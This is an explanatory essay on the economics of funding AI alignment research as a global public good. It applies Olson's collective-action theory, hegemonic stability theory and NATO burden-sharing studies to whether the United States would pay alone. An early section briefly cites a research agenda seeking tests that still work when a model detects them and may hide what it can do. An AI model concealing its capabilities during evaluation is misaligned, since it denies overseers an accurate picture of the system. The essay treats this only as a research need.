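# Whether the United States would fund AI alignment research alone while other countries free-ride

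## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It is needed because developers train these systems on large amounts of data and reward them for good answers, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and what a system learns can differ from what its developers meant to teach. AI companies, charitable donors and governments all pay for some of this research.

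Anyone who builds or uses AI, in any country, can benefit from published alignment research. A government that funds this research therefore benefits its rivals and allies as well as its own citizens, and it may prefer to wait for another government to pay. The United States is the obvious candidate, since most of the leading developers are American. Two older theories bear on whether it would pay while other countries contribute little or nothing. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) argued that one member of a group sometimes gains enough from a shared good to buy it for everybody. Hegemonic stability theory, from international relations, is the view that international public goods are supplied when one leading state is able and willing to supply them.

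### Who can use the results

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives a fair idea of what alignment research involves. It calls for tests that still work when a model can detect them and may hide what it can do, and for ways to verify the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. The agenda covers AI safety as a whole, so it also includes defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and screening of commercial DNA orders, which are not alignment research. Much of the writing on public goods and AI is also about AI safety as a whole, and its arguments apply best to alignment where they concern knowledge.

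A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that others cannot easily be kept from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces both conditions to the economist Paul Samuelson. For example, if a laboratory in California publishes a way to detect when a model is concealing its reasoning, a company in Seoul can run the same test the next day. The laboratory can still use the method, and it cannot easily stop the company from using it too.

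The first condition holds for any piece of knowledge, but the second depends on whether the owner keeps others from using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether people can be excluded from a good is a matter of technology, not logic. For research, the relevant technology is secrecy. A company can keep an alignment method to itself, and a state can classify one. The method is then a club good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) defines as something that members can share without loss and outsiders cannot use.

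AI companies already keep much of their work private. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of them. This figure covers training in general, but many alignment methods are training methods, so companies could easily withhold those too.

A government might also withhold results it would otherwise like to share. Blomquist and colleagues point out that work on some safety measures also makes AI systems more capable, which makes a state wary of sharing those measures with a military rival. They add that some measures may require advanced AI to carry out, in which case a country without strong models gains little from reading the research. Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful, calling research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", at least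 outside sensitive intellectual property.

Alignment knowledge and the safety it brings are separate goods, and the safety is much harder to withhold from foreigners. If an American company uses an unpublished method to stop its own model from causing harm abroad, foreign developers do not get the method, but foreign residents still face less risk.

### Free-riding, groups and kinds of good

Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A country free-rides if it spends nothing on alignment while its developers use methods published in the United States, even if it is too poor to contribute or has never considered doing so. Each contributor bears the whole cost of its contribution but receives only part of the benefit, so each may do better by not contributing, even though all would do better if everyone contributed. Blomquist and colleagues expect free-riding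 from countries, companies and research institutions.

How bad the problem gets depends on the group, and Olson distinguished three kinds.

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to pay its whole cost alone: a shipping line that owns most of the vessels in a harbour would build the lighthouse by itself.
- In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice who pays: four farms need a drainage ditch that none would dig alone, and each can see whether the others turn up with spades.
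- In a latent group, the members are so many that nobody notices whether any one of them pays: millions of drivers want cleaner air, and no single driver's exhaust makes a difference to it.

Olson presumed that a privileged group would get its collective good. An intermediate group might get one, but only with some coordination. A latent group would get nothing unless someone coerced its members or rewarded them individually for contributing.

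Even a large group, such as the world's nearly 200 governments, may not be latent, because if its members are very unequal, one may gain enough to justify paying alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers may be in this position on AI safety.

Economists also sort public goods by how separate contributions combine. The level of a summation good depends on the total of all contributions, as with cuts in carbon emissions. The level of a single-best-effort good depends on the largest single effort, as when one laboratory's vaccine formula serves everybody. The level of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort, as when a whole island floods because one landowner left a gap in the sea wall. A free-rider therefore does little damage to a single-best-effort good but can ruin a weakest-link good.

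### Where the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late November 2026, the leading frontier developers were American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, with 65 points, on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a composite of tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that it had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index when it was released (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models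 may fall behind*.

A ranking by users shows a similar pattern. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top ten places in the week of 16–22 November, and the highest-ranked Chinese model came 22nd (ITHome, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026).

| Country | Leading developers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | The first three lead; Meta ranks close to them on some tests |
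| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Based in London, owned by Google's American parent company |
| China | Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and others | Months behind on most measures, level on some |
| France | Mistral | Well behind the frontier in 2025 |
| South Korea | LG AI Research | Notable models, none at the frontier |

Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, lists DeepMind's models under both the United Kingdom and the United States in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a table of models up to December 2025. Stanford HAI credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 and the whole United Kingdom with one, so it counted at most one of Google's models as British. The profits go to an American company, but some of the research staff work and are paid in London, so Britain has a larger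 interest in the industry than a list of company headquarters would suggest.

Mistral trailed OpenAI in May 2025. Its best model in Epoch AI's table scored about 135 on a combined capability scale, when OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 147.

The Chinese laboratories are the main test of the premise. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks third, ten points behind the leader and well within the margin of error. It is eleven places above Google's best model, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is seventh. The overall gap between American and Chinese models also changes quickly. In March 2026 the top American model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). By November, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and attributed this to export controls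 on chips and new barriers against copying American models. It also noted that Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which accounts for part of the wider gap on that index.

So the premise is right about the leading developers but less certain about those just below them. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models in 2025, against 30 Chinese, 5 South Korean and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong, but a model can qualify as notable by being state of the art, historically significant or highly cited. Gul describes dozens of Chinese companies as having competitive models. If a model nine months behind the leader still counts as near the frontier, China may have as many frontier developers as the United States, or more. Those Chinese developers are also close enough to the frontier to use American alignment results soon after publication.

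### What it would mean for the United States to pay

The more of the AI industry a country has, the more it can expect to gain from AI that works as intended. A country's national stake in a public good is the part of the worldwide benefit that goes to its own residents, firms and government. The efficient amount of the good is the amount at which one more dollar spent would bring the world exactly one dollar of benefit. A country that considers only its national stake may spend far less than the efficient amount. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a quarter of every benefit from alignment research goes to the United States, and that each further billion dollars achieves less than the one before.

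| Spending | Added benefit to the world | Added benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Second $1 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Third $1 billion | $3 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Fourth $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Fifth $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.125 billion |

Without being foolish or spiteful, an American government that counted only its own country's gains would stop at $2 billion, because the third billion would cost more than it returned to Americans. The United States would gain $7 billion from that spending, and other countries would gain $21 billion without paying anything. Yet the efficient amount, which counts every country's gains, is $4 billion.

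"Would the United States fund alignment research alone?" can therefore mean three different things:

1. Would it pay something? A single grant of $10 million would be enough for a yes.
2. Would it pay the amount that serves its own interest, which is $2 billion in the example?
3. Would it pay the efficient amount, which is $4 billion?

Olson also asked separately whether a group would get any of a good at all, how much of it a member acting independently would buy, and whether that amount would be best for the group. He usually concluded that it would be too little, even when one member was willing to pay. So the United States may award a new federal grant for alignment research while the world still spends far too little on it.

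"Alone," in Olson's sense, means that the United States would pay even if no other country did. A British or Canadian grant does not refute that, since the United States might have paid without it.

"The United States" can mean the federal government or the whole country. Federal spending is money that Congress appropriates and agencies hand out. National spending also includes what American companies and donors pay, such as the salary of an alignment researcher at OpenAI. A government can, in principle, weigh the benefit to all its citizens, while a company weighs its profits. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to underspend on safety because they bear the costs and cannot capture all the benefits.

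Companies may still fund some alignment research. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, are holding back their adoption. A company that can show its agents follow instructions therefore has a selling point. It might pay for a good deal of alignment research for that reason, even if no one in the US government has compared the national stake with the cost.

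## The case that the United States would pay alone

The argument that the United States would pay alone rests on self-interest. If Americans receive a large enough share of the benefit of alignment research, the US government gains on net even if it pays the full cost, and other countries' free-riding gives it no reason to refuse. In the first chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson calculated how large that share must be.

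### When one member pays for everybody

Take a group that wants some public good. Let V stand for the good's benefit to the whole group, C for its cost, and F for the share of the benefit that goes to one particular member. That member's own benefit is F × V, and it gains by paying the entire cost if

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C/V.

A member of a group has reason to pay alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the ratio of cost to total benefit. Olson's example was property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Suppose the campaign costs $10,000 and would save the owners $100,000 in total. The cost is a tenth of the benefit, so anyone who owns more than a tenth of the taxable property would gain by funding the campaign alone. The owner of a large estate might well do so, and the owner of a cottage would then get the rebate without paying for the campaign.

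Even a member with a small share of the benefit can pass this test. If the group's total benefit from a good is fifty times its cost, any member who gets more than 2% of that benefit would rather pay for the good alone than go without it.

The United States has long supplied some international goods in this way. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks outbreaks and isolates new microbes around the world. American taxpayers fund the agency to protect themselves, and people in other countries are safer as a result.

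A privileged group can still fail to get its good if several members would each gain by paying for it alone, because each may hold back, expecting another to act. Olson doubted that members would keep making this mistake forever. But alignment research is most useful before developers release the systems it concerns, so waiting even a few years could make it much less useful.

The condition settles whether a member pays anything at all, which Olson thought the more important question. How much it pays depends on what the next dollar would bring. The member keeps buying while its own share of the added benefit exceeds the added cost, and it stops when

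F × (added benefit to the group) = added cost.

The efficient amount satisfies the same equation without the F. Since F is less than one, the member stops short of it.

### A worked example

Suppose alignment research is worth 20 times the square root of what the world spends on it, with both figures in billions of dollars. Spending $1 billion then produces $20 billion in benefits, $4 billion produces $40 billion, and $100 billion produces $200 billion. These numbers are invented too, and the square root is a simple way to model diminishing returns.

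If the world already spends T billion dollars, one more dollar produces 10/√T dollars of benefit worldwide (the derivative of 20√T). Spending is efficient when this benefit equals one dollar, which happens at $100 billion. A country that receives 40% of the benefit gets only 4/√T dollars from one more dollar, so it stops adding money when total spending reaches $16 billion. A country that receives 20% gets 2/√T dollars and would stop at $4 billion.

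| Share of the benefit | What the country would buy alone | Benefit to the world | Benefit to the country | What it keeps after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | $40 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 40% | $16 billion | $80 billion | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 60% | $36 billion | $120 billion | $72 billion | $36 billion |
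| 100% | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |

The country with a 40% share of the world's benefit passes Olson's test comfortably, because the $16 billion cost is only 20% of that benefit. It pays the full cost and still comes out $16 billion ahead, while the rest of the world gets $48 billion in benefits without paying.

The country with a 20% share would have bought $4 billion of research if nobody else had bought any. With $16 billion already provided, its first dollar would bring it only 50 cents of benefit, so it pays nothing. If it gave $1 billion anyway, the larger country would cut its own budget by $1 billion and the total would stay at $16 billion, an effect economists call crowding out.

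So one country funds the research by itself, but it buys only $16 billion of it when the efficient amount is $100 billion. The world loses less than this gap suggests, because the first billions do the most good. After costs, the world gains $64 billion out of a possible $100 billion. A country with 60% of the benefit would still buy only $36 billion of research, so it would need a very large share to come near the efficient amount.

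The square root makes the first few dollars so productive that any country, however small its share, would buy a little research on its own. Olson instead expected the first unit of a public good to be disproportionately expensive in most cases, because someone has to set up an organisation or build something large before anyone benefits. Suppose that alignment research produces nothing until someone has spent $10 billion on computers and staff, on top of the sums in the table. The country with a 40% share would then pay $26 billion for benefits of $32 billion, a net gain of $6 billion. The country with a 20% share would have to pay $14 billion for benefits of $8 billion, so it would not start. High start-up costs can therefore leave just one country with a reason to act.

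By Olson's reasoning, the group would reach $100 billion only if its members shared each added cost in the same proportion as they share the added benefit. If the country with a 40% share of the benefit paid only 40 cents of each further dollar, it would compare 4/√T with 0.4 and want spending to continue until T reached $100 billion. Every other country paying in proportion to its benefit would want the same total. Under any other division, at least one member pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, so it stops contributing too early. Olson saw the same problem in farm tenancies, where a tenant who buys all the fertiliser but keeps only half the crop will use too little fertiliser.

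### The exploitation of the great by the small

In the example, the country with 40% of the benefit pays the whole cost. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. The smaller countries in the example aren't acting dishonestly. They pay nothing because they already have more research than they would have bought for themselves.

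The "great" member is the one that places the highest total value on the good. It is usually large and rich, but need not be. Olson (2008) illustrated this with two demand curves in *collective action*, an entry for a dictionary of economics. The party with the higher curve buys the amount at which its curve meets the marginal cost. Every party with a lower curve then gets that amount free and buys none. Similarly, Olson expected a city to pay more than its share for roads that suburban commuters use.

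In the worked example, the country with a 40% share would gain nothing by refusing to pay until the others contributed. If it announced that it would spend nothing, and the country with a 20% share believed this, the smaller country would buy $4 billion of research. The world's benefit would be $40 billion, and the larger country would get $16 billion of that, the same amount it keeps after costs when it pays for all the research itself.

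However, the announcement is hard to believe. Once the smaller country had spent its $4 billion, the larger one could add $12 billion of its own and end up with $20 billion after costs instead of $16 billion. The smaller country can work this out in advance and wait. Olson argued more generally that a large member that withholds its contribution hurts itself more than it hurts a small one, so its threats are not very credible. It also has little to gain from bargaining, since a small member would contribute only a small amount even if the bargain succeeded.

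Olson admitted that the result in which small members pay nothing is too extreme. A country that has already spent heavily on a public good has less left for everything else and becomes more reluctant to spend further. A country that gets the good free is in effect a little richer and may spend some of the savings on more of the same good. Because of these income effects, we can realistically expect the largest member to pay a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, and the others to pay something.

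### The argument applied to AI

In August 2016, AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applied a closely related argument to advanced AI in a blog post. The post relies on *Why Cooperate?*, in which the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. Besides the summation, single-best-effort and weakest-link kinds, Barrett lists goods that require countries to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and goods that require them all to do the same thing, such as using one standard for measuring time.

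Asteroid defence is the post's example of a single-best-effort good. At least one country probably has the means to deflect an asteroid and enough to lose to do so without help. Barrett put knowledge in the same class.

AI Impacts considered how to classify "friendly AI", meaning an AI far more capable than people that is safe and benefits humanity as a whole. Building one is partly a technical task, because developers must get the system to adopt the values they intend and be able to keep it under control. AI Impacts classed these technical challenges, taken in isolation, as a single-best-effort good. It concluded that governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve them, provided that governments were leading the development of AI and were not racing each other.

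The condition about governments mainly limits the argument's scope. Barrett's scheme concerns what national governments have reason to do, but AI Impacts acknowledged that industry was leading AI development in 2016, and it still is in 2026. The US government still has a reason to pay, because Americans would gain from reliable AI whoever built it. But industry's lead makes the prediction less certain, because the government can hope that companies will pay to make their own systems safe. It could hardly avoid paying if it were building a dangerous system itself.

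The condition about races is more damaging. AI Impacts feared that a country in control of such a system would try to keep the benefits for itself. Other countries would expect this and see any leader as a threat, so each might put speed ahead of safety. The comparison with asteroid defence fails here because a country might get ahead of its rivals by neglecting the safety of its AI, but not by neglecting asteroid defence.

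Suppose the country with a 40% share in the worked example has a rival with a 20% share, and counts every dollar of benefit to the rival as a loss of 50 cents to itself. Its effective share falls from 40% to 30%, so it would buy $9 billion of research instead of $16 billion. Moderate hostility therefore reduces the research a country would fund alone but doesn't eliminate it. If the country counted each dollar to the rival as a loss of two dollars, its effective share would be zero and it would publish nothing.

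AI Impacts raised the further difficulty that advanced AI might be decades away. By then China and India might far surpass the United States economically, and Brazil and Russia might rival its influence. In Olson's terms, the largest member would get a smaller share of the benefit and so would buy less alone.

The post relies on an analogy and doesn't estimate what the research would cost or what any country would gain. Its conclusion also depends on alignment research being a single-best-effort good. But it does show how someone can be pessimistic about international cooperation on AI and still expect one government to fund the technical work.

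### The test on NATO

The record of government spending on alignment is still too short to test Olson's argument. Economists have tested it mostly on military alliances, especially NATO. In the main study, *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser asked why the United States bore so much of the cost of defending Western Europe when the Europeans were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves.

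Olson and Zeckhauser's "An Economic Theory of Alliances" begins with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. If both kept their pre-alliance armies, each would have more protection than it wanted at the price. Big Atlantis would cut its army until the combined forces were only as large as the army it would have chosen alone. That is still more than Little Atlantis would have chosen, so Little Atlantis would disband its own forces. Income effects weaken this result, as they do in Olson's book, but the larger ally should still spend a bigger percentage of its income on defence.

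Olson and Zeckhauser tested this prediction using 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by gross national product and by the percentage of that product they spent on defence, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49, which was statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, and the relationship remained when they allowed for income per head. The United States ranked first on both measures, spending 9.0% of its product on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7%.

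With only 14 countries, one or two can substantially change the correlation. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence burden, at 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser used its war against the independence movement in Angola as an example of military spending for purely national ends. Leaving out Portugal raises the correlation to 0.73, while leaving out only the United States lowers it to 0.36, which is not statistically significant. The 1964 figures are therefore better evidence about the United States and its allies taken together than about differences among the allies.

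The study also describes two situations in which allies should share the burden more evenly. Allies whose forces also bring them national benefits, as Portugal's did, have a reason to keep them whatever the others do. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may end up with larger combined forces. Allies in great danger may also keep up their own efforts when others protect them, because they want all the extra protection they can get. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American mobilisation increasingly strengthened its side. A government as frightened of misaligned AI as Britain was of Germany might not free-ride either.

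Olson and Zeckhauser thought the United States could not have forced its allies to pay more by threatening to disarm, because the Soviet Union might have taken advantage before the bargaining was over, and the savings would then have been worthless. A threat to stop alignment work could have the same problem if the American government believed a serious failure might be irreversible.

Olson and Zeckhauser also considered the United Nations, whose members owed fixed quotas. They predicted that larger countries would be more likely to pay theirs in full. According to the RAND Corporation's summary of the work, the UN data supported them too.

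### How later studies revised the result

The link between size and burden weakened over time. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015), which reviews the later research, reports that Todd Sandler and John Forbes found a correlation of 0.32 for 1960 and 0.10 for 1975. The correlation was no longer statistically significant after 1967. Another study in the review controlled for several other influences on spending and found that the effect of economic size fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards but remained significant.

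Sandler, Keith Hartley and other economists explained the decline by what the money bought. Nuclear missiles that deterred a Soviet attack protected every ally at once, while tank divisions and air-defence batteries mainly protected the country where they were stationed. In 1967 NATO moved from all-out nuclear retaliation to a strategy of "flexible response", which gave conventional forces a larger role. Each ally then had to buy more of its own protection, so free-riding became less attractive. Economists call this explanation the joint product model because one defence budget produces both shared and private benefits.

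Alignment spending could divide in a similar way. A published training method resembles the missile, since every country can use it, while a laboratory that checks AI systems before a country's own ministries buy them resembles the air-defence battery. If the joint product model is right, even small countries would pay for such a laboratory but leave the general research to the United States.

Plümper and Neumayer were not fully persuaded by this explanation. They pointed out that a country with good defences at home risks less by helping an ally, so protective weapons may make its promises more believable and thus benefit the ally. But their main complaint was about the evidence both sides had used. The United States had troops in about 150 countries and roughly 80% of the world's aircraft carriers, while Denmark had few interests beyond northern Europe and the North Atlantic. The United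 States would have spent a larger share of its income on defence even if NATO had never existed, so its larger share does not prove that Denmark was free-riding. Oneal and Whatley (1996) had already noted in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88* that researchers had rarely checked whether larger countries outside alliances also spent proportionally more.

To avoid the problem, Plümper and Neumayer compared changes in military spending from 1956 to 1988 instead of levels. They estimated how much each smaller ally's spending grew when American spending grew, and how much it grew when Soviet spending rose faster than American spending, then added the two responses. An ally that fully matched either American growth or the faster Soviet growth would score 1. They counted any ally that scored below 1 as a free-rider.

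All but one of the smaller allies were free-riders. But the smallest did not free-ride more than the medium-sized ones, which contradicts Olson and Zeckhauser. Geography seems to have mattered more than size. Once Plümper and Neumayer excluded Portugal as an outlier, allies that bordered the Warsaw Pact, or were within 150 miles of it by sea, free-rode less than those further away.

They acknowledged that their method would miss a free-rider that spent very little in 1956 and then kept pace with the United States. They also chose a demanding threshold of 1, which an ally can fall below while raising its budget every year. Glenn Palmer, whose work they reviewed, found that the smaller allies raised their defence spending when the United States raised its own, though by less. In the worked example above, a smaller country responds to American spending by cutting its own to nothing, which NATO's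 smaller members did not do. Together they supplied about 32% of the alliance's military spending from 1955 to 1988, although no single one supplied more than 7.4%.

A different objection comes from *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, in which Lanoszka argued that Cold War allies did not turn to free-riding as a first resort. He attributed any apparent free-riding by European countries today to a bargain with the United States in which they agreed not to acquire their own nuclear weapons. On that view, the United States got something in return for part of what it seemed to give away. An American government might likewise fund alignment research for everybody if other countries gave it something in return, such as a promise not to build certain systems.

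These studies reasonably support the claim that one dominant country will pay a large share of the cost while its partners contribute less than they could. They give much less support to the more specific prediction that each country's free-riding depends on its size. They also cannot show whether the United States would have paid if its allies had contributed nothing, because that never happened. Finally, they concern defense against an armed enemy, which the United States wanted for itself, and a government may find it easier to justify spending on that than on research into a risk that is harder to see.

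### What the argument depends on

Later economists have found that several of Olson's propositions hold only under particular assumptions. Together, the propositions hold up best when contributions simply add up, each new member slightly reduces the benefit left for the others, taking part has a cost of its own, and every member takes the others' spending as given. The case that the United States would pay alone depends little on some of these assumptions, but it could fail if others are false.

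A growing number of free-riders does not weaken the American reason to pay for alignment research, because a published method is just as useful to Americans if 20 countries use it or 190 do. Olson argued that larger groups are less likely to supply themselves with a good, partly because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. That is true of a fishery, where every new boat leaves fewer fish, but not of published research. More free-riders do widen the gap between what the United States would fund and the efficient amount, because the American government leaves out the benefits to more people when it decides how much to spend.

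The costs of taking part also matter little, because a country that pays alone avoids them. They include the expense of finding partners and agreeing on who pays what, and they tend to rise with the number of members.

The tendency for the largest member to pay most is less reliable, because it depends on countries of different sizes wanting the good about equally, relative to their means. Israel usually spends a larger percentage of its income on defence than the United States, its far larger ally, because it is in more danger. A small country that feared misaligned AI much more than the United States did could likewise spend a larger share of its income on alignment research.

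A country can sometimes also change the outcome by moving first. If the United States could bind itself to a small budget, for example through a law that would be hard to repeal, other countries would have to take that budget as fixed and decide what to add, which would shift some of the burden to them. In the worked example, the larger country's bluff fails only because everyone knows it can change its mind.

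How contributions combine matters most. A single-best-effort good needs only one country that is rich and willing enough to provide it alone, and a larger group is more likely to include one. With a weakest-link good, one country cannot succeed just by spending more at home. It has to pay for improvements in the countries that are doing least, and if there are many of these, that may cost more than even a rich country can afford. Some goods are useless until spending passes a threshold, as when firefighters cannot contain a blaze until enough of them arrive. A country that could afford only part of the cost of such a good has no reason to start alone, but it may gladly contribute if it can be sure that others will make up the rest.

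Even a single-best-effort good can go unfunded if no country stands out in its stake or its means. If a dozen governments had the same modest stake in alignment research and the same means, the benefit to each might be less than the cost, and none would be the obvious one to start.

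## The case that it would pay only while it leads and is willing

In Olson's theory, a country pays for a public good if its own gain exceeds the cost. But hegemonic stability theory grew out of a case in which a country had the stake and the money and still refused. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger asked why the slump of 1929 became so deep and lasted so long, and concluded that the world economy had nobody to steady it. *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015), an essay on the book, quotes his verdict on 1929 to 1931: "Britain could not act as a stabilizer, and the United States would not."

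### Able but unwilling

Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, lists the three jobs Kindleberger gave the stabiliser. It had to keep its market open to other countries' exports, make long-term loans abroad when business was bad, and supply emergency money in a financial crisis. Kindleberger thought Britain had played this role in the late nineteenth century and the United States after the Second World War. He accepted that the leader might carry more than its share of the cost while others free-rode. He had seen a government do this himself, having helped in 1947 to draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe.

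Kindleberger partly blamed the length of the Depression on a quarrel between internationalists and nationalists among President Roosevelt's advisers. The nationalists won, and Roosevelt declined to lead the World Economic Conference of 1933. The United States had the same stake in a world recovery whichever side won. A forecast of American spending on alignment research should therefore consider whether someone in office wants to spend the money, as well as the country's stake in the research.

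A government can tax everyone in its country who benefits from a public good, but no international government exists to tax countries. The title of Kindleberger's 1986 lecture, *International Public Goods without International Government*, refers to this problem. Unless governments agree to share the cost, a leader has to pay for an international public good itself or find a way to make the others contribute.

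For alignment, ability is the easier condition for the United States to meet. Steadying the world economy takes an enormous market and a currency that other countries trust, whereas funding alignment research takes researchers, computing power and access to advanced models. The United States could lose a good deal of its economic lead and still have all three.

### Paying others and punishing them

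The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner adapted Kindleberger's idea, replacing his public-spirited leader with a self-interested one. Their dominant state keeps order because it benefits from order, and it may use threats to make others share the cost. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, called the two versions "benevolent" and "coercive". Everyone gains under a benevolent leader, but a coercive one may push the costs onto smaller states and keep most of the benefit.

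Olson's largest member could threaten only to withhold its own contribution, while a coercive leader can make other threats, such as restricting trade or withdrawing military protection.

Punishment can be expensive for the leader too, as Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, showed with a model of two countries that have fixed exchange rates. A country that devalues its currency takes sales from the other, but it also unsettles the monetary system and so harms both. Let g be what the devaluing country gains in sales, c the total harm from one devaluation, and s the smaller country's share of the world economy. Each country bears the harm in proportion to its size. The smaller one is tempted to devalue if g > sc, and the larger one will retaliate only if g > (1 − s)c. The smaller country can therefore devalue without punishment whenever

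sc < g < (1 − s)c.

Suppose each devaluation causes $10 billion of harm, shared in proportion to economic size, and gains the devaluing country $4 billion. If the smaller country makes up a tenth of the world economy, it bears $1 billion of harm for a gain of $4 billion, so it devalues. The larger country could win back the $4 billion by devaluing too, but it would suffer another $9 billion of harm, so it accepts the loss. If the two countries were the same size, each would bear $5 billion of harm for a gain of $4 billion, and neither would devalue. Eichengreen concluded that a dominant country is unlikely to wreck the system itself but also unlikely to stop small countries from cheating.

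The same reasoning helps distinguish between the threats the United States could make over alignment. If it withheld safety methods from a free-rider, that country's AI systems might become more dangerous and could harm Americans, among others. Refusing to sell the country chips would hurt the United States much less, as long as other buyers were waiting for the chips.

### What happens if the leader declines

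Much of the early writing on hegemonic stability assumed that American leadership was already ending. Cohen reports that the American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter 25 years later. But the decline had mostly levelled off by the end of the 1980s, and much of it came from other countries recovering from the war. Robert Keohane, the political scientist who named the theory and criticised it, later conceded that the title of his 1984 book, *After Hegemony*, was premature.

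History only partly supports the theory. Krasner examined six periods between 1820 and the 1970s to see if trade was more open when one state dominated, and his argument explained three of them. Eichengreen found that negotiation among governments was central to the monetary system even when one country dominated. The United States may therefore need partners' cooperation even when its lead is largest.

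Snidal objected on more basic grounds that the theory assumes states cannot act together without a leader, which he thought was probably false. He used simple formal models to show that a leader's decline can leave countries better off as a group, with a fairer division of the gains.

The earlier worked example shows how this could happen. In it, a country with 40% of the benefit buys $16 billion of research alone. Now suppose that no country has such a large share and three have 20% each. Any one of them acting alone would stop at $4 billion. If they agree to split every cost equally, they act like a single country with a 60% share and buy $36 billion of research, more than twice what the dominant country would have bought. Each pays $12 billion and receives $24 billion in benefits.

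Keeping all three in the agreement is difficult. If one left and the other two carried on, they would buy $16 billion of research between them, and the country that left would get $16 billion in benefits without paying, more than the $12 billion it gained as a member. It will stay only if it expects the agreement to collapse without it, but the other two have good reason to carry on.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a leader's decline, but they called his argument for this ill-founded and offered a different model. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, worked out conditions under which several countries contribute without a binding agreement because each does better by contributing, given what the others do. Their model has more than one stable outcome,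 and the countries disagree about which is best because each would rather somebody else paid. If the United States stepped back from alignment research, Britain, Japan and the European Union might be able to replace it between them but spend years arguing over who should pay.

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane answered such arguments by pointing to institutions he studied as international regimes. These are the shared principles, rules and ways of making decisions that governments come to expect of one another in an area such as trade. He argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. A dominant country may be needed to set one up, but the regime can outlast that country's dominance because governments value having it.

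This is less reassuring for alignment than for trade. The United States spent decades building trade institutions with its allies before anyone worried about its decline. The nearest equivalent for alignment is a network of government AI safety institutes, which the United States helped launch in November 2024, two months before the administration responsible left office. On Keohane's reasoning, alignment is still at the stage where a willing leader matters most.

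Keohane also worried about American willingness to lead, writing in 1984 that the United States had become less ready to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled having argued that American "egoism" would make the country less willing to invest in leadership. He was wrong, or at least early, about the loss of American power, but that mistake does not weaken his point about willingness.

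### Sharing with allies only

Another critic, John Conybeare, doubted that free trade, the theory's standard example, was a public good. A country can exclude particular foreigners from free trade by putting a tariff or quota on their goods. He also argued that countries compete for the benefits of trade, so one country's use of an open market can leave less for another.

Hausken and Plümper replied that goods need not be purely public or purely private. Governments can exclude a country from an open trading system, but they have to make a political decision to do so and pay to monitor and enforce the exclusion. If they do nothing, the system stays open to everyone, much as a public good would.

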